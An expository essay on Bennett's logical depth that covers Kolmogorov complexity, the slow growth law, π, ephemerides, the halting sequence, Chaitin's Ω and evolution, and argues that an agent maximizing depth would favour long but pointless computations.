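# Logical depth as a thing to maximize, and the deep but pointless outputs of long computations

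## What logical depth measures and what maximizing it would mean

The logical depth of an object is, roughly, the time a computer needs to produce it from one of its shortest descriptions. Charles Bennett, a physicist at IBM, devised the measure in the 1970s to distinguish things with an eventful history, such as a human body or a book, from things without one, such as a crystal or a gas. A crystal has a short description (a small cell of atoms and the number of times it repeats), from which a computer can quickly produce the whole crystal. A gas has a very long description, because it must list the position of each molecule, but the computer only has to copy that list. Both are therefore shallow. An object is deep when its shortest descriptions are noticeably shorter than the object itself and a computer needs a long time to produce the object from them.

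The mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov raised the worry that short descriptions can be slow to unpack before the notion had its name. He did so at the end of a 1965 paper and promised to return to it, but never published the sequel, as Semenov, Shen and Vereshchagin recount in *Kolmogorov's Last Discovery?* (2023). Gregory Chaitin, another founder of the field, published Bennett's version in 1977, and Bennett published his own full account in 1988. More recently, Sunehag's *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) bases a theory of machine capability on a version of the notion he calls computational depth, the least work needed to produce an output from a near-shortest program.

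### Strings, programs and Kolmogorov complexity

The theory deals in strings, finite sequences of 0s and 1s. A genome is easily written as a string, and so is a photograph, or a list of molecular positions rounded to some precision. To talk about descriptions one fixes a universal machine U, a computer that can imitate any other computer when given a suitable program. A program p is itself a string, and U(p) = x means that U, started on p, prints x and halts. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) is the length in bits of the shortest such program:

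K(x) = min { |p| : U(p) = x }.

The machine must be able to detect where a program ends without an end marker. The proof of the slow growth law below relies on this when it joins two programs together. The choice of U changes K by at most a constant, because a program for one machine runs on another with a translator in front of it, and the translator's length doesn't depend on x.

There are 2^n strings of n bits and fewer than 2^(n−c) programs shorter than n−c bits, so fewer than one string in 2^c has a program that short. For a million coin flips and c = 20, fewer than one sequence in a million has a program shorter than 999,980 bits. Noise therefore has nearly the highest complexity a string of its length can have. A book of the same length has less, because spelling, grammar and sense constrain what the next letter can be. Bennett, in *Complexity in the Universe*, concludes that K measures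 randomness, and that whatever information an organized object contains reflects its leftover randomness, not its organization.

Reversing the ranking would put crystals first. Favoring the middle of the ranking fails too. Bennett (2013) points out in *Computation and Civilization*, a talk on computing and ethics, that organization does not correspond to any intermediate amount of order. For example, a string of half a million zeros followed by half a million coin flips has intermediate complexity but no meaningful organization.

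Bennett wanted instead to measure buried redundancy, the parts of a message that a receiver could in principle work out unaided, but only with considerable effort. *Algorithmic statistics* (Vereshchagin and Shen, 2016) quotes a passage in which he equates the value of a message with "the amount of mathematical or other work plausibly done by its originator", work the receiver need not repeat. Semenov and colleagues retell an example that Leonard Adleman gave in 1979. The number 2^136 + 1 has a short description and is quick to compute, while a random number of that size has no short description. The phrase "the largest prime factor of 2^136 + 1" is also a short description, but computing that factor's digits means factoring a 41-digit number, which took a lot of work in 1979.

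### Bennett's definition in four steps

The programs that print x can be seen as rival explanations of how x came about. By Occam's razor the shortest is the most plausible, so its running time is the number of steps in the most plausible history of x. In an earlier chapter, *Dissipation, Information, Computational Complexity and the Definition of Organization*, Bennett informally describes depth as the length of the causal or deductive path from a thing's plausible origin to the thing. His first tentative definition of the depth of x is therefore the running time of its shortest program.

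The running time of a string's shortest program is an unstable measure of its depth. Suppose the shortest program for some string has 5,000 bits and runs for a trillion steps, while a 5,003-bit program prints the same string in a million steps. The depth is then a trillion. But altering a few bits of the string, or switching to a slightly different machine, could make the second program the shorter one, and the depth would fall to a million.

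So Bennett's second attempt adds a tolerance, the significance level s. The depth of x at level s is the running time of the fastest program that outputs x and is at most s bits longer than the shortest such program. In the example, the depth is a trillion steps for s up to 2 and a million steps for s of 3 or more. Depth never rises as s grows, because a larger s only admits more programs.

The second definition still miscounts when many programs have the same length. Random coin flips produce a particular 1,000-bit program with probability 2^−1000. If 2^50 different programs of 1,050 bits all print x, the probability of producing any one of them is also 2^−1000, so together they should count as much as the 1,000-bit program in explaining x. At s = 10, the second definition excludes them all. Bennett's third definition therefore uses these probabilities directly. Let P(x) be the probability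 that U, fed coin flips as its program, prints x and halts, and let Pₜ(x) be the part of that probability due to programs that halt within t steps. The depth of x at level s is the smallest t at which Pₜ(x) is at least 2^−s times P(x). If Pₜ(x) is still below that threshold, we can reject the hypothesis that x arose in fewer than t steps as confidently as we would reject the prediction that a fair coin will land tails s times in a row.

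The definition Bennett finally adopted goes back to individual programs. With T(p) for the running time of p, and in the form he gives in a 2018 talk, *Occam's Razor, Boltzmann's Brain and Wigner's Friend*, it is

Dₛ(x) = min { T(p) : U(p) = x and |p| − K(p) < s }.

In words, it is the running time of the fastest program for x that nobody could shorten by s bits or more. *On Logical Depth and the Running Time of Shortest Programs* (Antunes, Souto and Vitányi, 2013) has "at most" instead of "less than", a difference of one bit. The second version compared a program with the shortest program for x, whereas the adopted definition compares it with the shortest description of the program itself. A program far longer than the shortest one for x can therefore still count if it contains no slack. Nearly all of the 1,050-bit programs above count, because their fifty extra bits are free choices that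 no description can leave out. If x is deep, every quicker account of its origin "contains s bits worth of ad-hoc assumptions", as Bennett puts it in *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?* (2012).

The third and fourth versions are nearly equivalent. Bennett proved, and Antunes and colleagues reprove, that shifting s by about K(s) bits converts the fourth version to the third with the same running time. For s = 1,000, the shift is tens of bits. Bennett preferred the fourth because it appeared to give a stronger slow growth law.

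A simpler definition is enough for everyday purposes. We can call a program for x near-minimal if it is at most s bits longer than the shortest one, and define D(x) as the running time of the fastest near-minimal program. Any near-minimal program also passes the stricter-looking test in the formula, up to a constant, because a much shorter description of the program would yield a much shorter description of x. The simpler definition can therefore overstate depth but not understate it by much. It is unclear whether it ever overstates depth badly. Bennett thought there might be objects that have many fast programs but no small fast one, though he had no proof.

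Depth can still be fragile even with a significance level. A small change to the string or the machine now shifts the curve a few bits to the left or right, which is harmless where the curve is flat but not where it drops sharply. Antunes and colleagues constructed an infinite sequence of strings, each one bit longer than the last, for which raising the significance level s by a single bit reduces the depth from values that outgrow every computable function to values that a computable function gives. A claim that something is deep therefore means little without the value of s.

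### A million zeros and a million coin flips

A loop that prints "0" a million times needs the number 1,000,000, which is 20 bits in binary, plus the loop's instructions. If the whole program is 200 bits, it can't be shortened by more than 200 bits, so it qualifies at s = 300. It takes a million steps to print the zeros and perhaps a few million more to keep the counter. The depth at s = 300 is therefore at most a few million steps, and at least a million, because each zero takes a step to write.

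For the coin flips, one program contains the whole sequence and copies it out. It must also encode the sequence's length so that the machine stops in the right place. Antunes and colleagues describe a simple code that does this in 41 bits, which brings the program to 1,000,041 bits plus a short copying routine. The shortest program has at least 999,980 bits, except with a probability of about one in a million. The difference is then at most about 60 bits plus the routine, so s = 300 should again be ample. Copying n bits takes on the order of n log n steps on their reference machine, which here is some multiple of twenty million.

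The complexities of the two strings differ by a factor of thousands, but both have a depth of roughly the time it takes to print them. A perfect crystal is shallow like the string of zeros, and a gas is shallow like the string of coin flips. Bennett notes that a string alternating zeros with random bits is also shallow, because a machine can quickly rebuild it from the random bits.

*Complexity in the Universe* gives Bennett's short proof that deep strings exist. Consider the N-bit strings that programs running for fewer than 2^N steps produce with probability at least 2^(−N/2). Probabilities add up to at most one, so there are at most 2^(N/2) such strings, and most N-bit strings are not among them. Let x be the first that is not, in dictionary order. This definition describes x in about log N + c bits, where c is a constant, so P(x) is fairly large, but fast programs contribute less than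 2^(−N/2) to it. The string is therefore 2^N steps deep with about N/2 − log N − c bits of confidence. Computing x this way would take time doubly exponential in N, far beyond anything physical. Strings like this are the easiest to prove deep, and they have no interest apart from their depth.

### The slow growth law

Bennett held that, under any acceptable definition of organization, a quick process should not be able to create organization from nothing. The main theorem about logical depth is that it obeys such a rule, and this is also the main argument for depth as a measure of organization.

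The precise statement for finite strings, from his 1988 paper, runs as follows. Take a string x and let a program q, chosen by coin flips, turn it into an output y in T(q, x) steps. Fix two significance levels s₁ < s₂. Then the probability that

D(y) at level s₂ exceeds D(x) at level s₁ + T(q, x) + c

is less than C · 2^(s₁ − s₂), where c and C depend only on the machine. With s₂ fifty bits above s₁, the chance of an output deeper than its input by more than the time spent is C divided by about 10^15. For one particular, deterministic program q there is no chance involved: the inequality cannot occur once s₂ exceeds s₁ by more than the length of q plus a constant.

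The proof joins two programs. Let p be the fastest program for x that qualifies at level s₁. Appending q to p gives a program that makes x and then turns x into y, in D(x) + T(q, x) steps plus a little overhead. This program qualifies at level s₂ if its slack is small enough. Since p can be read off from the joined program, a very short description of the whole would give a very short description of p, which is impossible because p qualifies at level s₁. The slack is therefore at most s₁ plus the length of q plus a constant, which proves the deterministic case. If q consists of coin flips, we can do better because coin flips rarely compress. The chance that adding q increases the slack by k bits is at most a constant times 2^−k, and setting k = s₂ − s₁ gives the law.

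Logical depth has a counterpart for infinite sequences, where constants and polynomial factors drop out. An infinite sequence is strongly deep if, for every computable time limit, the shortest program that prints its first n bits within the limit is longer than the shortest program that prints them at any speed, by a margin that grows without bound as n increases. Computable sequences and random sequences are not strongly deep, which matches the result for the zeros and the coin flips. Bienvenu and Porter (2024), in *Bridging Computational Notions of Depth*, prove the law in a few lines. If a procedure that always finishes computes a strongly deep sequence X from Y, then Y was already strongly deep. They measure depth by dividing the monkey's probability for a string by the probability that some computable distribution assigns to it. Pushing the computable distribution through the procedure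 gives each output the total probability of the inputs that lead to it, and the ratio at the output is then at most a constant times the ratio at the input. They also prove that a machine with an endless supply of coin flips and no time limit has probability zero of computing any strongly deep sequence. An agent in the physical world therefore could not expect to make one, and would be accumulating the finite kind of depth.

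The law limits only how fast depth can grow, so a fire can still make a library shallow in an afternoon. The law also allows two shallow things to be deep together. Let x be a deep string, r a random string of equal length, and y the string that has a 1 wherever x and r differ and a 0 elsewhere. Taken alone, y is as random as r, so both are shallow, but anyone who has both can quickly recover x, so the pair is deep. For such cases Bennett uses relative depth, written D(x/y), which is the depth of x when y is given. The same idea is central to Sunehag's account of learning, in which a result that is deep from one starting point can be shallow from a later one that includes the products of related work.

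### What changes with the machine

Changing the universal machine changes Kolmogorov complexity by at most a constant, but it can change running times much more. In Bennett's example, one machine may need t² + 4t + 23 steps to imitate t steps of another, so a depth of a billion on the first kind of machine could become a depth of about 10^18 on the second. The slowdown is much smaller among ordinary Turing machines. Antunes and colleagues cite the classical result that a machine with two work tapes can imitate n steps of a machine with any fixed number of tapes in a multiple of n log n steps. Still, if one object's depth is ten times another's, or even its square, the comparison may come out differently on a different machine, so only larger gaps reflect the objects themselves.

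The strings also have to be long. At a conference, Bennett said they should be longer than the program that makes one simple universal machine imitate another, which is typically a few thousand bits. Another participant imagined an operating system that prints the human genome whenever someone presses "H". Bennett replied that such a machine is not simple, and that complexities measured on it would differ from those measured on an ordinary machine by a constant as large as the information in the genome. On that machine the genome would be shallow at every reasonable s. The reference machine therefore has to be simple, and anyone who uses depth to judge outcomes has to choose it beforehand.

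A less obvious choice is whether the machine is serial or parallel. Bennett raised this when someone asked whether a small by-product of a civilization is as complex as the civilization itself. On a serial machine, the steps of separate processes add up, so a civilization can be deeper than its by-product by all the history that the by-product does not require. On a machine that simulates everything in parallel without slowing down, including whatever would plausibly have happened alongside the by-product takes no extra time. Maximizing serial depth therefore favors many unrelated long computations, while maximizing parallel depth mainly favors the single longest one.

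### A depth maximizer

A depth maximizer is an agent or policy that ranks outcomes only by their logical depth. If we fix a plain machine U and a level s and write each possible outcome as a string, the maximizer prefers the deeper string. It would have to estimate depth, because no algorithm computes it in general.

Bennett suggested depth as a measure of good in his 2013 talk. Clément Vidal and Jean-Paul Delahaye have built an ethics on organized complexity, and their *Organized Complexity* (2016) presents depth as an attempt to measure the real value of information. Sebastian Benthall has proposed depth measured relative to humanity as an objective for a superintelligent machine.

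It follows from the definitions alone that the agent would have no use for a universe of crystal or static. It would also gain almost nothing from copies, since repeating a string hardly changes its depth. By the slow growth law, it would have to run long computations, not just write down programs for them. Bennett calls such unrun programs ambitious. They determine a long computation but contain no evidence that anybody has carried it out, and they may be entirely shallow.

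A long history adds no depth if a computer can simulate it quickly, as may be the case with the ageing of a rock. The same is true of a long computation. Sunehag describes Hashlife, an algorithm for simulating the Game of Life, a grid of cells that evolves by a simple fixed rule. Hashlife stores blocks it has met before together with their futures, so it can skip much of the step-by-step simulation whenever a pattern recurs. A long run full of recurring patterns may therefore be much less deep than it looks. Depth also depends on when a run stops. Bennett considers a closed system that runs for a random, enormously long time after reaching equilibrium. Recreating its n-bit state by replaying the history requires specifying the exact number of steps, which takes about n bits, as many as the state itself. A program that copies out the state is then just as short and far quicker, so the state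 is shallow despite its long history. An agent maximizing depth would want runs whose length has a brief description, and it would want to keep the results.

None of these conditions involves life, meaning or use. Organisms and books qualify, if they do, because the most plausible account of how they came about is long. A machine that runs an arbitrary procedure for a trillion steps, with no shortcut to the answer, would qualify on the same grounds. A depth maximizer might favour organisms and cultures, or any long computation without a shortcut might serve it as well. The slow growth law gives some reason to fear the second, because it limits depth by the number of steps, whatever the steps are for. If the agent has a limited number of steps, it will look for processes that waste few of them, and it is far from obvious that living things are such processes. When someone asked Bennett whether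 our universe is deeper than any other conceivable one, he said he did not know, but guessed that there might be others with "less wasted motion than ours".

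## Tables of answers: π, planetary positions and the halting problem

Bennett first made the case for depth as a kind of value in his 1988 paper, by comparing a record of coin tosses with an ephemeris, a table of the positions of the moon and planets for every day of a century. The coin tosses contain a lot of information but have almost no value. The ephemeris contains no more information than the equations of motion and starting positions used to calculate it, which fit on a few pages, but it saves its owner from repeating the calculation. The positions are the kind of buried redundancy that, for Bennett, gives a message its value.

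If depth tracks value anywhere, it should do so for tables like this one.

### From work saved to value

By the definition of depth, a deep table saves its receiver a long computation. To conclude that the table is valuable, we must also assume that the receiver would otherwise have done the computation, or would at least have liked to know the result.

Suppose an astronomer computes a second ephemeris for a solar system in which Jupiter has twice its real mass. The program differs from the first in a few digits and takes about as long to run, and as far as anyone can tell, the two tables are equally deep. Sailors could navigate by the first, but the second is useful for little except perhaps a paper on how Jupiter affects the other planets. After a few hundred more tables, each with a larger mass for Jupiter, a new one wouldn't be useful even for that, though it would still take as long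 to compute.

The extra premise is easy to overlook because it usually holds when people make the tables. People seldom spend years calculating things no one has a use for, so the work behind a table is decent evidence that somebody wanted the result. The work behind a depth maximizer's table would not be evidence of that, because the maximizer would do it for the sake of depth, whether or not anyone wanted the answer.

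In his 2013 talk, Bennett described a good deed as one that builds something that would be hard to replace if someone destroyed it. He raised the objection that a nuclear weapon is complex but not good, and suggested averaging over the consequences, since the bombing of Hiroshima destroyed a great deal of complexity in a few seconds. Averaging may deal with deep things that destroy other deep things, but it doesn't exclude the ephemeris with the heavy Jupiter, which harms no one and would be just as hard to replace as the real one.

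Even a table that people want can lose its value when calculating the entries takes less effort than storing them and looking them up, as happened to printed tables of primes. The table's depth stays the same, because depth is measured by the number of steps, regardless of how much effort each step takes.

### How deep are planetary positions and π?

An ephemeris with ten bodies, three coordinates for each and 40 bits per coordinate has 1,200 bits for each day, or about 44 million bits for a century. The program that produces it needs the masses, the starting positions and velocities, and a method for advancing the bodies in small time steps. If a simple machine takes five million steps to advance the planets by one day, the whole table takes about 2 × 10^11 steps. This is about four thousand times the table's length in bits, and the ratio stays roughly the same however many years the table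 covers, because each further day adds the same number of bits and the same number of steps.

The digits of π look more promising. Bennett cites the decimal expansion of π as something that seems complex although it has no self-similar structure. The digits look random, but a short program prints them. Their logical depth depends on how long that program has to run.

The fastest known methods derive from Gauss's arithmetic-geometric mean, which is found by repeatedly replacing two numbers with their average and the square root of their product. Richard Brent and Eugene Salamin showed independently in 1976 how to use this process to compute π, with the number of correct digits roughly doubling in each round. A million digits take about twenty rounds, and n bits take about log n rounds. Each round consists of a few multiplications, divisions and square roots on n-bit numbers, all of which take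 about as long as multiplication. David Harvey and Joris van der Hoeven have shown that multiplication takes on the order of n log n steps on a machine with several tapes, so the total is on the order of n (log n)² steps.

As with the million zeros, this running time is an upper limit on the depth once s exceeds the program's fixed length, and printing sets a lower limit of n steps. The depth of the first n bits of π is therefore between n and a constant times n (log n)², so by this measure π is not much deeper than a string of zeros. The factor (log n)² is about 470 for a million decimal digits, or 3.3 million bits, and about 2,500 for a quadrillion bits. The string becomes 300 million times longer, while the maximum ratio of depth to printing time grows about fivefold.

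The labour someone spent on a table can be very different from the table's depth. William Shanks worked for years by hand to publish 707 decimals of π in 1873, of which the first 527 were right. His labour did not make the correct digits any deeper, and at fewer than two thousand bits they are too short for depth to mean much anyway. Depth measures the work of the fastest near-minimal program, including programs nobody has discovered yet, so a new algorithm can lower our estimate of an object's depth.

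Bennett's more careful example is the second million digits of π. A small, slow program can compute π, discard the first million digits and print the next million, but no small, fast program is known to print the same digits. He says only that this string might be deep, and that this is unproven. A more extreme example is the million bits of π that come after the first 10^15. Their starting point has a very short description, but every known short program needs at least about 10^15 steps to reach it, a billion times the length of the output. If no shortcut exists, this stretch is far deeper for its length than the beginning of π.

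Geometry and physics need only the first few dozen digits of π, and hardly anyone needs a particular million bits from much further along. Tables of planetary positions also become less useful further out. The astronomer Jacques Laskar found in 1989 that small errors in the planets' positions grow about tenfold every ten million years, so an error of 15 metres in the Earth's position today grows to about 150 million kilometres, the Earth's distance from the sun, in a hundred million years. A program with exact starting numbers would still print a definite table for one century at the end of that period, after about a million times the work of the ordinary table, but the table would not show where the real planets will be. In both cases, a depth maximizer would choose the part that takes longest to reach over the part that people use.

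### The halting sequence and Chaitin's omega

The best example in favour of depth is the halting sequence, which goes through all programs in order and has a 1 for each program that eventually halts and a 0 for each that runs forever. Alan Turing proved that no program can compute it. If we had this sequence, we could answer many open questions by looking up one bit. For example, we could write a program that checks the even numbers from 4 upward and halts if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Its entry is 0 exactly if Goldbach's conjecture is true.

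The halting sequence contains little information for its length. Juedes, Lathrop and Lutz explain in *Computational Depth and Reducibility* that its first n bits follow from a single number, the count of programs among the first n that halt. For a million programs, this is a 20-bit number. Once we know it, we can run all the programs in parallel until that many have halted. The rest will never halt, so the table is complete. However, no computable function of n limits how long this takes. Among Turing machines with two symbols and five states, the slowest to halt from a blank tape takes 47,176,870 steps. With six states, the longest known halting run exceeds a tower of fifteen 10s, each the exponent of the one below.

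So there is a short description and an enormously long computation, and Bennett proved that the halting sequence is strongly deep.

Chaitin's omega, written Ω, holds the same information in far fewer digits. It is the probability that the universal machine halts when we feed it coin flips as its program. Each halting program of k bits adds 2^−k to Ω, because k coin flips produce it with that probability. The first n binary digits of Ω are enough to decide which programs of up to n bits halt. There can be as many as 2^n programs of n bits, so forty digits could be enough to decide whether each of about a trillion programs halts.

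Bennett describes how to get the answers out with a balance. The left pan holds a weight equal to the first n digits of Ω. All programs run in parallel, and each program of k bits that halts adds a weight of 2^−k to the right pan. Eventually the balance tips, and any program of up to n bits that has not halted by then never will.

For example, suppose Ω begins 0.101, which is 5/8, so that Ω lies between 5/8 and 6/8. We run programs until the weights on the right exceed 5/8. If a 3-bit program that is still running halted later, it would add another 1/8 and push the total above 6/8, which is more than Ω. So it can't halt, and neither can any shorter program still running, because it would add even more.

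Going the other way, from the halting sequence to Ω, is quick because each digit takes one lookup. Consider a program that runs all programs in parallel and halts as soon as the total weight of those that have halted exceeds 1/2. Whether it halts is one entry in the halting sequence. In our example it does, so the first digit is 1. The total never exceeds 3/4, so the second digit is 0, but it does exceed 5/8, so the third is 1.

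The halting sequence and Ω can each be computed from the other, but their depths are at opposite extremes. No program much shorter than n bits prints the first n digits of Ω, so Ω is shallow, like a string of coin flips. This fits the slow growth law, under which a quick procedure may turn the deep halting sequence into the shallow Ω, but no quick procedure may do the reverse. The method for recovering the halting sequence from Ω is slow because it has to wait for the slowest programs that halt.

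Bennett calls Ω "nearly useless" for this reason, despite everything it contains. Here depth clearly does better than a measure of information. Anyone with the halting sequence can look up an answer at once, whereas anyone with Ω still has to do all the work. If the answers are worth having, Bennett's account of messages should capture this difference in value.

### Why useful sequences are deep

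*Feasible Depth* reports that Bennett took the depth of the halting sequence as evidence of its usefulness. Juedes and his colleagues then proved an implication in the other direction, that every weakly useful sequence is strongly deep.

A sequence is decidable if some program computes each of its bits. A sequence x is strongly useful if programs that can look up bits of x can compute every decidable sequence within a single computable time limit, which may depend on the position of the bit but not on the sequence being computed. The halting sequence is strongly useful. We can find the nth bit of a decidable sequence by writing a program that computes the bit, halts if it is 1 and otherwise runs forever, and then looking up whether that program halts. Writing the program takes little time, however long it would take to run.

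Weak usefulness is a weaker condition, requiring only that the decidable sequences that can be computed from x within the limit form a set that is not negligible among all decidable sequences. A set of decidable sequences is negligible if a gambler who bets at fair odds on one bit after another can use a single computable strategy to win unlimited money on every sequence in the set.

The definition is interesting because of its fixed time limit. Without x, the sequences that programs can decide within any one computable limit form a negligible set. A decidable x doesn't help, since a program could recompute it instead of looking it up, so no decidable sequence is weakly useful. A random x doesn't help either. For polynomial time limits, Juedes and colleagues cite the result that a random sequence gives access only to the problems that a computer could solve in polynomial time, with a small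 chance of error, using coin flips, which are easy to obtain.

The theorem follows quickly from the slow growth law. Fix a computable time limit t. For almost every decidable sequence, the shortest program that outputs the first n bits within t has nearly n bits. Without the limit, about log n bits are enough, because the description only has to contain n and a fixed-length program that decides the sequence. The difference grows in proportion to n, so almost every decidable sequence is deep for t. Now let x be weakly useful. The set of sequences that x makes available quickly is not negligible, while the set of decidable sequences that are not deep for t is, so x quickly makes at least one deep sequence y available. By the slow growth law, x must itself be deep for a somewhat smaller time limit. Since we can choose t as large as we like, x is strongly deep.

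The theorem covers more than the halting sequence. Juedes and colleagues show that some weakly useful sequences are strictly weaker than the halting sequence, meaning that no program can use them to compute it, even with unlimited time.

### Deep sequences that are not useful

Lathrop and Lutz, answering a question posed by Juedes, proved in *Recursive Computational Depth* that the converse is false, so some strongly deep sequences are not weakly useful. The converse matters more for a depth maximizer because, if it were true, pursuing depth would at least guarantee a supply of answers.

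They did this by finding a stronger property than strong depth. In a strongly deep sequence, every computable time limit leaves some compressible structure undiscovered. Lathrop and Lutz also require that there is always a larger computable limit that uncovers more of it, by any chosen number of bits. They compare a sequence with this property to a great book that keeps rewarding further readings. A strongly deep sequence without the property is like a book whose value is inexhaustible, but from which no reader can get any more after a certain number of readings. Every weakly useful sequence has the stronger property, so a strongly deep sequence without it is not weakly useful.

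To show that such sequences exist, they built one that defeats every computable betting strategy. The construction adds one bit at a time, always picking the bit on which a pool of strategies, taken together, wins least. Another strategy joins the pool only when the sequence is so long that specifying the new strategy adds almost nothing to the description. The first n bits therefore have nearly the shortest description that any n-bit string can have, yet programs with a computable time limit can compress them hardly at all. The sequence is strongly deep by a margin of nearly n bits, which is about the largest possible.

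This sequence is therefore effectively random noise to any process with a computable time limit. Lathrop and Lutz remark that when a deep sequence lacks their stronger property, its depth seems to come less from a computational history than from "something utterly noncomputational". They also conjectured that even the stronger property does not guarantee weak usefulness.

A user with no time limit could still get something out of such a sequence. Moser and Stephan (2015), in *Depth, Highness and DNR degrees*, found that the computing power depth implies when time is unlimited depends on the margin. If the margin is a fixed fraction of n, the sequence must be high, which means that a program with access to it can compute a function that eventually outgrows every computable function. The sequence of Lathrop and Lutz has such a margin, and Juedes and colleagues had shown that some program can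 compute a weakly useful sequence from any high one. The answers can therefore be extracted, but no computable limit can hold for the time this takes, because otherwise the original sequence would itself be weakly useful. Ω has the same limitation, but it is shallow, while this sequence is extremely deep. Depth and usefulness therefore do not go together here as they did in the halting sequence.

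Depth guarantees even less when the margin is smaller. Moser and Stephan constructed a deep sequence whose margin grows without bound, but more slowly than n. The sequence is low, meaning that the halting problem for programs with access to it is no harder than the ordinary halting problem. In general, a sequence with such a margin must either be high or allow a program to compute a function whose value at each number e differs from the output of program e on input e. The second property is a weak guarantee, since random sequences have it too.

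All of these results concern infinite sequences, and the positive ones use a sense of "useful" that fits everyday tables badly. The ephemeris and the digits of π are decidable, so they are not weakly useful, however many people consult them. A sequence can also be weakly useful even if nobody cares about any of the decidable sequences it makes available, because the gambler's test counts questions regardless of whether anyone would ask them.

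A physical agent could never obtain the full halting sequence, but it could build a time-limited version by running each of the first billion programs for at most a trillion steps and recording which ones halt. This would take up to 10^21 steps, and a variant of Turing's argument rules out any general method much faster than running the programs. A few of the entries would be useful, such as those for programs that search for counterexamples to a conjecture, but most would be for arbitrary strings of instructions that no one had any reason to run. Someone who wanted answers would run only the interesting programs, perhaps for much longer. A depth maximizer would have no reason to prefer those programs, and would run whichever ones left the deepest record.

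## Bacteria, genomes and the work done by evolution

The tables in the last section are deep because of computations that somebody chose to run. Living things are the main candidates for depth that nobody chose to create, and people who propose depth as a value usually expect it to favour living things. Whether it does depends on where an organism's depth comes from and whether anything else could contain it.

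### A bottle of sterile nutrient

Bennett introduces the subject with a bottle of sterile nutrient solution. If a single bacterium gets in, the bottle soon fills with its descendants. If none gets in, the bottle stays sterile. The second law of thermodynamics doesn't explain this, though it may seem to, since bacteria look more orderly than broth.

The second law favours the growth of bacteria. In a bottle at a steady temperature, spontaneous changes lower the free energy, the part of the energy that can still do work. Fresh nutrient has more free energy than the culture that would feed on it, so turning into bacteria lowers the free energy, just as crystallization does in an oversaturated solution. Bennett notes that even without a first bacterium, nutrient is vastly more likely to turn into bacteria than bacteria are to turn back into fresh nutrient.

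Bennett attributes the bottle's sterility to the slow growth law instead. The broth is shallow because a program can list its molecules, and a quick process is unlikely to make anything deep from it. The law still allows life to begin over geological time. Bennett imagines a sealed, lit aquarium of lifeless chemicals. In an aquarium of ordinary size, life would hardly ever start and would be far more likely to die out, for instance after the fish had eaten all the plants. In a larger aquarium, life is more likely to start somewhere and less likely to die out everywhere at once. An aquarium the size of the Earth might be alive most of the time, and the fossil record so far shows one change from lifeless to living and none back.

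However, "quick" in the theorem means few steps, not few days. A litre of water contains about 3 × 10^25 molecules, and a detailed simulation advances them by about a millionth of a billionth of a second at a time, so a serial machine needs about 3 × 10^45 updates to simulate one day. The theorem rules out only bacteria whose depth exceeds that number of steps, and nobody knows whether any bacterium is that deep. Nearly all of the updates track water molecules colliding with one another, so we can be confident that no bacterium will appear, but this confidence comes from chemistry as much as from the theorem. Bennett calls the law that governs the bottle "putative".

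### Where a genome's depth would come from

Szabo (1994), in *Measuring Complexity*, compares a hot gas with the DNA of a California condor. Both take many bits to describe. The process that makes the gas doesn't select among arrangements of molecules, but over millions of years evolution sorted the condor's genes from those of its nearest relatives and of a vast number of failed birds. Szabo regards this sorting as the computation that makes the DNA deep.

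A made-up example shows how the sorting enters the definition. Suppose that one in a hundred billion random chains of 80 amino acids can do some job that a cell needs, and that trying chains at random is the fastest way to find one. With 20 kinds of amino acid, listing a chain takes about 346 bits. A program that tries random chains until one passes a simple test outputs any particular working chain with a probability of about 2^−309 rather than 2^−346, because only one chain in 2^37 passes. A plain listing of the chain is therefore about 37 bits longer than necessary.

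The other 309 bits record which of the working chains evolution happened to find. Another would have worked as well, so no computation can recover this choice, and the program must include it as data. Random mutations enter a genome's description in this way. The work of selection is the roughly hundred billion tests needed to recover the remaining 37 bits.

However, a program can also skip the search by including those 37 bits. At s = 40, it may list the chain, which is then shallow. At s = 10, by Bennett's probabilistic definition, the depth is about 100 million tests, because a search that short succeeds often enough to count. A bacterium with 4,000 such chains stays deep at much higher significance levels, because a program that lists them all is about 146,000 bits longer than it needs to be. Even at s = 1,000, the depth is still about 2 × 10^14 tests, roughly half of what the 4,000 searches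 take on average. If organisms are deep at a cautious significance level, it is because they combine many adaptations, each of which could be explained by luck on its own. Real selection improves genes that already work, so it needs fewer tests than blind trial, but the same reasoning applies to each improvement.

Bennett calls the choices that could just as well have gone otherwise "frozen accidents". As evidence that real genomes contain many of them, he cites noncoding DNA and differences of several percent between proteins that apparently do identical jobs in different species. In *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?*, he imagines replacing every accident in the Earth's history with the output of a pseudorandom generator, a short program whose output looks random. The organisms in that world would have very little Kolmogorov complexity, because a short program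 could reproduce them all, but they would be about as deep as ours.

Nobody has proved that any genome is deep. Compression programs reduce bacterial genomes to only a little under two bits per base, the size of a plain listing. We would expect this of a deep genome, whose regularities take enormous work to find, but also of one that consists mostly of accidents. *A Unified Paradigm of Organized Complexity and Semantic Information Theory* (2016) objects that some highly organized things may have low depth because their organization lies in the length of their description, not in the time needed to unpack it. The single chain at s = 40 would be a small example, since it is shallow but still does its job in the cell.

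### Counting evolution's operations

*An Estimate of the Total DNA in the Biosphere* (Landenmark, Forgan and Cockell, 2015) combines genome analysis with estimates of biomass to put the total at 5.3 × 10^31 (± 3.6 × 10^31) megabases. Using conservative rates for transcription, the copying of DNA into RNA, it estimates that the biosphere's computation exceeds 10^24 nucleotide operations per second. If that rate had held for four billion years, the total would be about 10^41 operations.

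The physicist Philip Kurian proposes a far larger figure in *Computational capacity of life in relation to the universe*. He starts from quantum mechanics, the speed of light, a universe of critical density and an experiment in which protein fibres from the cell's internal skeleton showed superradiance, a collective emission of light. He conjectures that all eukaryotes, the organisms with complex cells, could have performed about as many operations on Earth as there are Planck times (roughly 5 × 10^−44 seconds each) in the age of the universe. ZME Science reports this as about 10^60 operations, compared with about 10^120 for the whole universe.

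The two totals differ by a factor of 10^19, largely because Landenmark and colleagues count nucleotides, while Kurian counts the fastest changes of state that the fibres might support. Scientific American's *To Find Life in the Universe, Find the Computation* treats each amino acid that a cell adds to a protein as a step of computation. It cites a 2017 finding by Chris Kempes and colleagues that this step uses at most ten times the Landauer limit, the least energy that physics allows for erasing a bit. Counting cell divisions or deaths would give another total.

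None of these figures measures depth. The depth of the biosphere could be far smaller than the number of operations, because cells transcribe the same genes over and over, and a program that had computed a gene once wouldn't need to repeat the work. The depth could also be larger, because a count of transcribed nucleotides leaves out protein folding and which organisms eat which, and a simulation of evolution might have to include both. Bennett says one can usually find an upper limit on depth by simulating the whole process. A lower limit is much harder to find, because it requires showing that no equally simple cause could have produced the same result more quickly.

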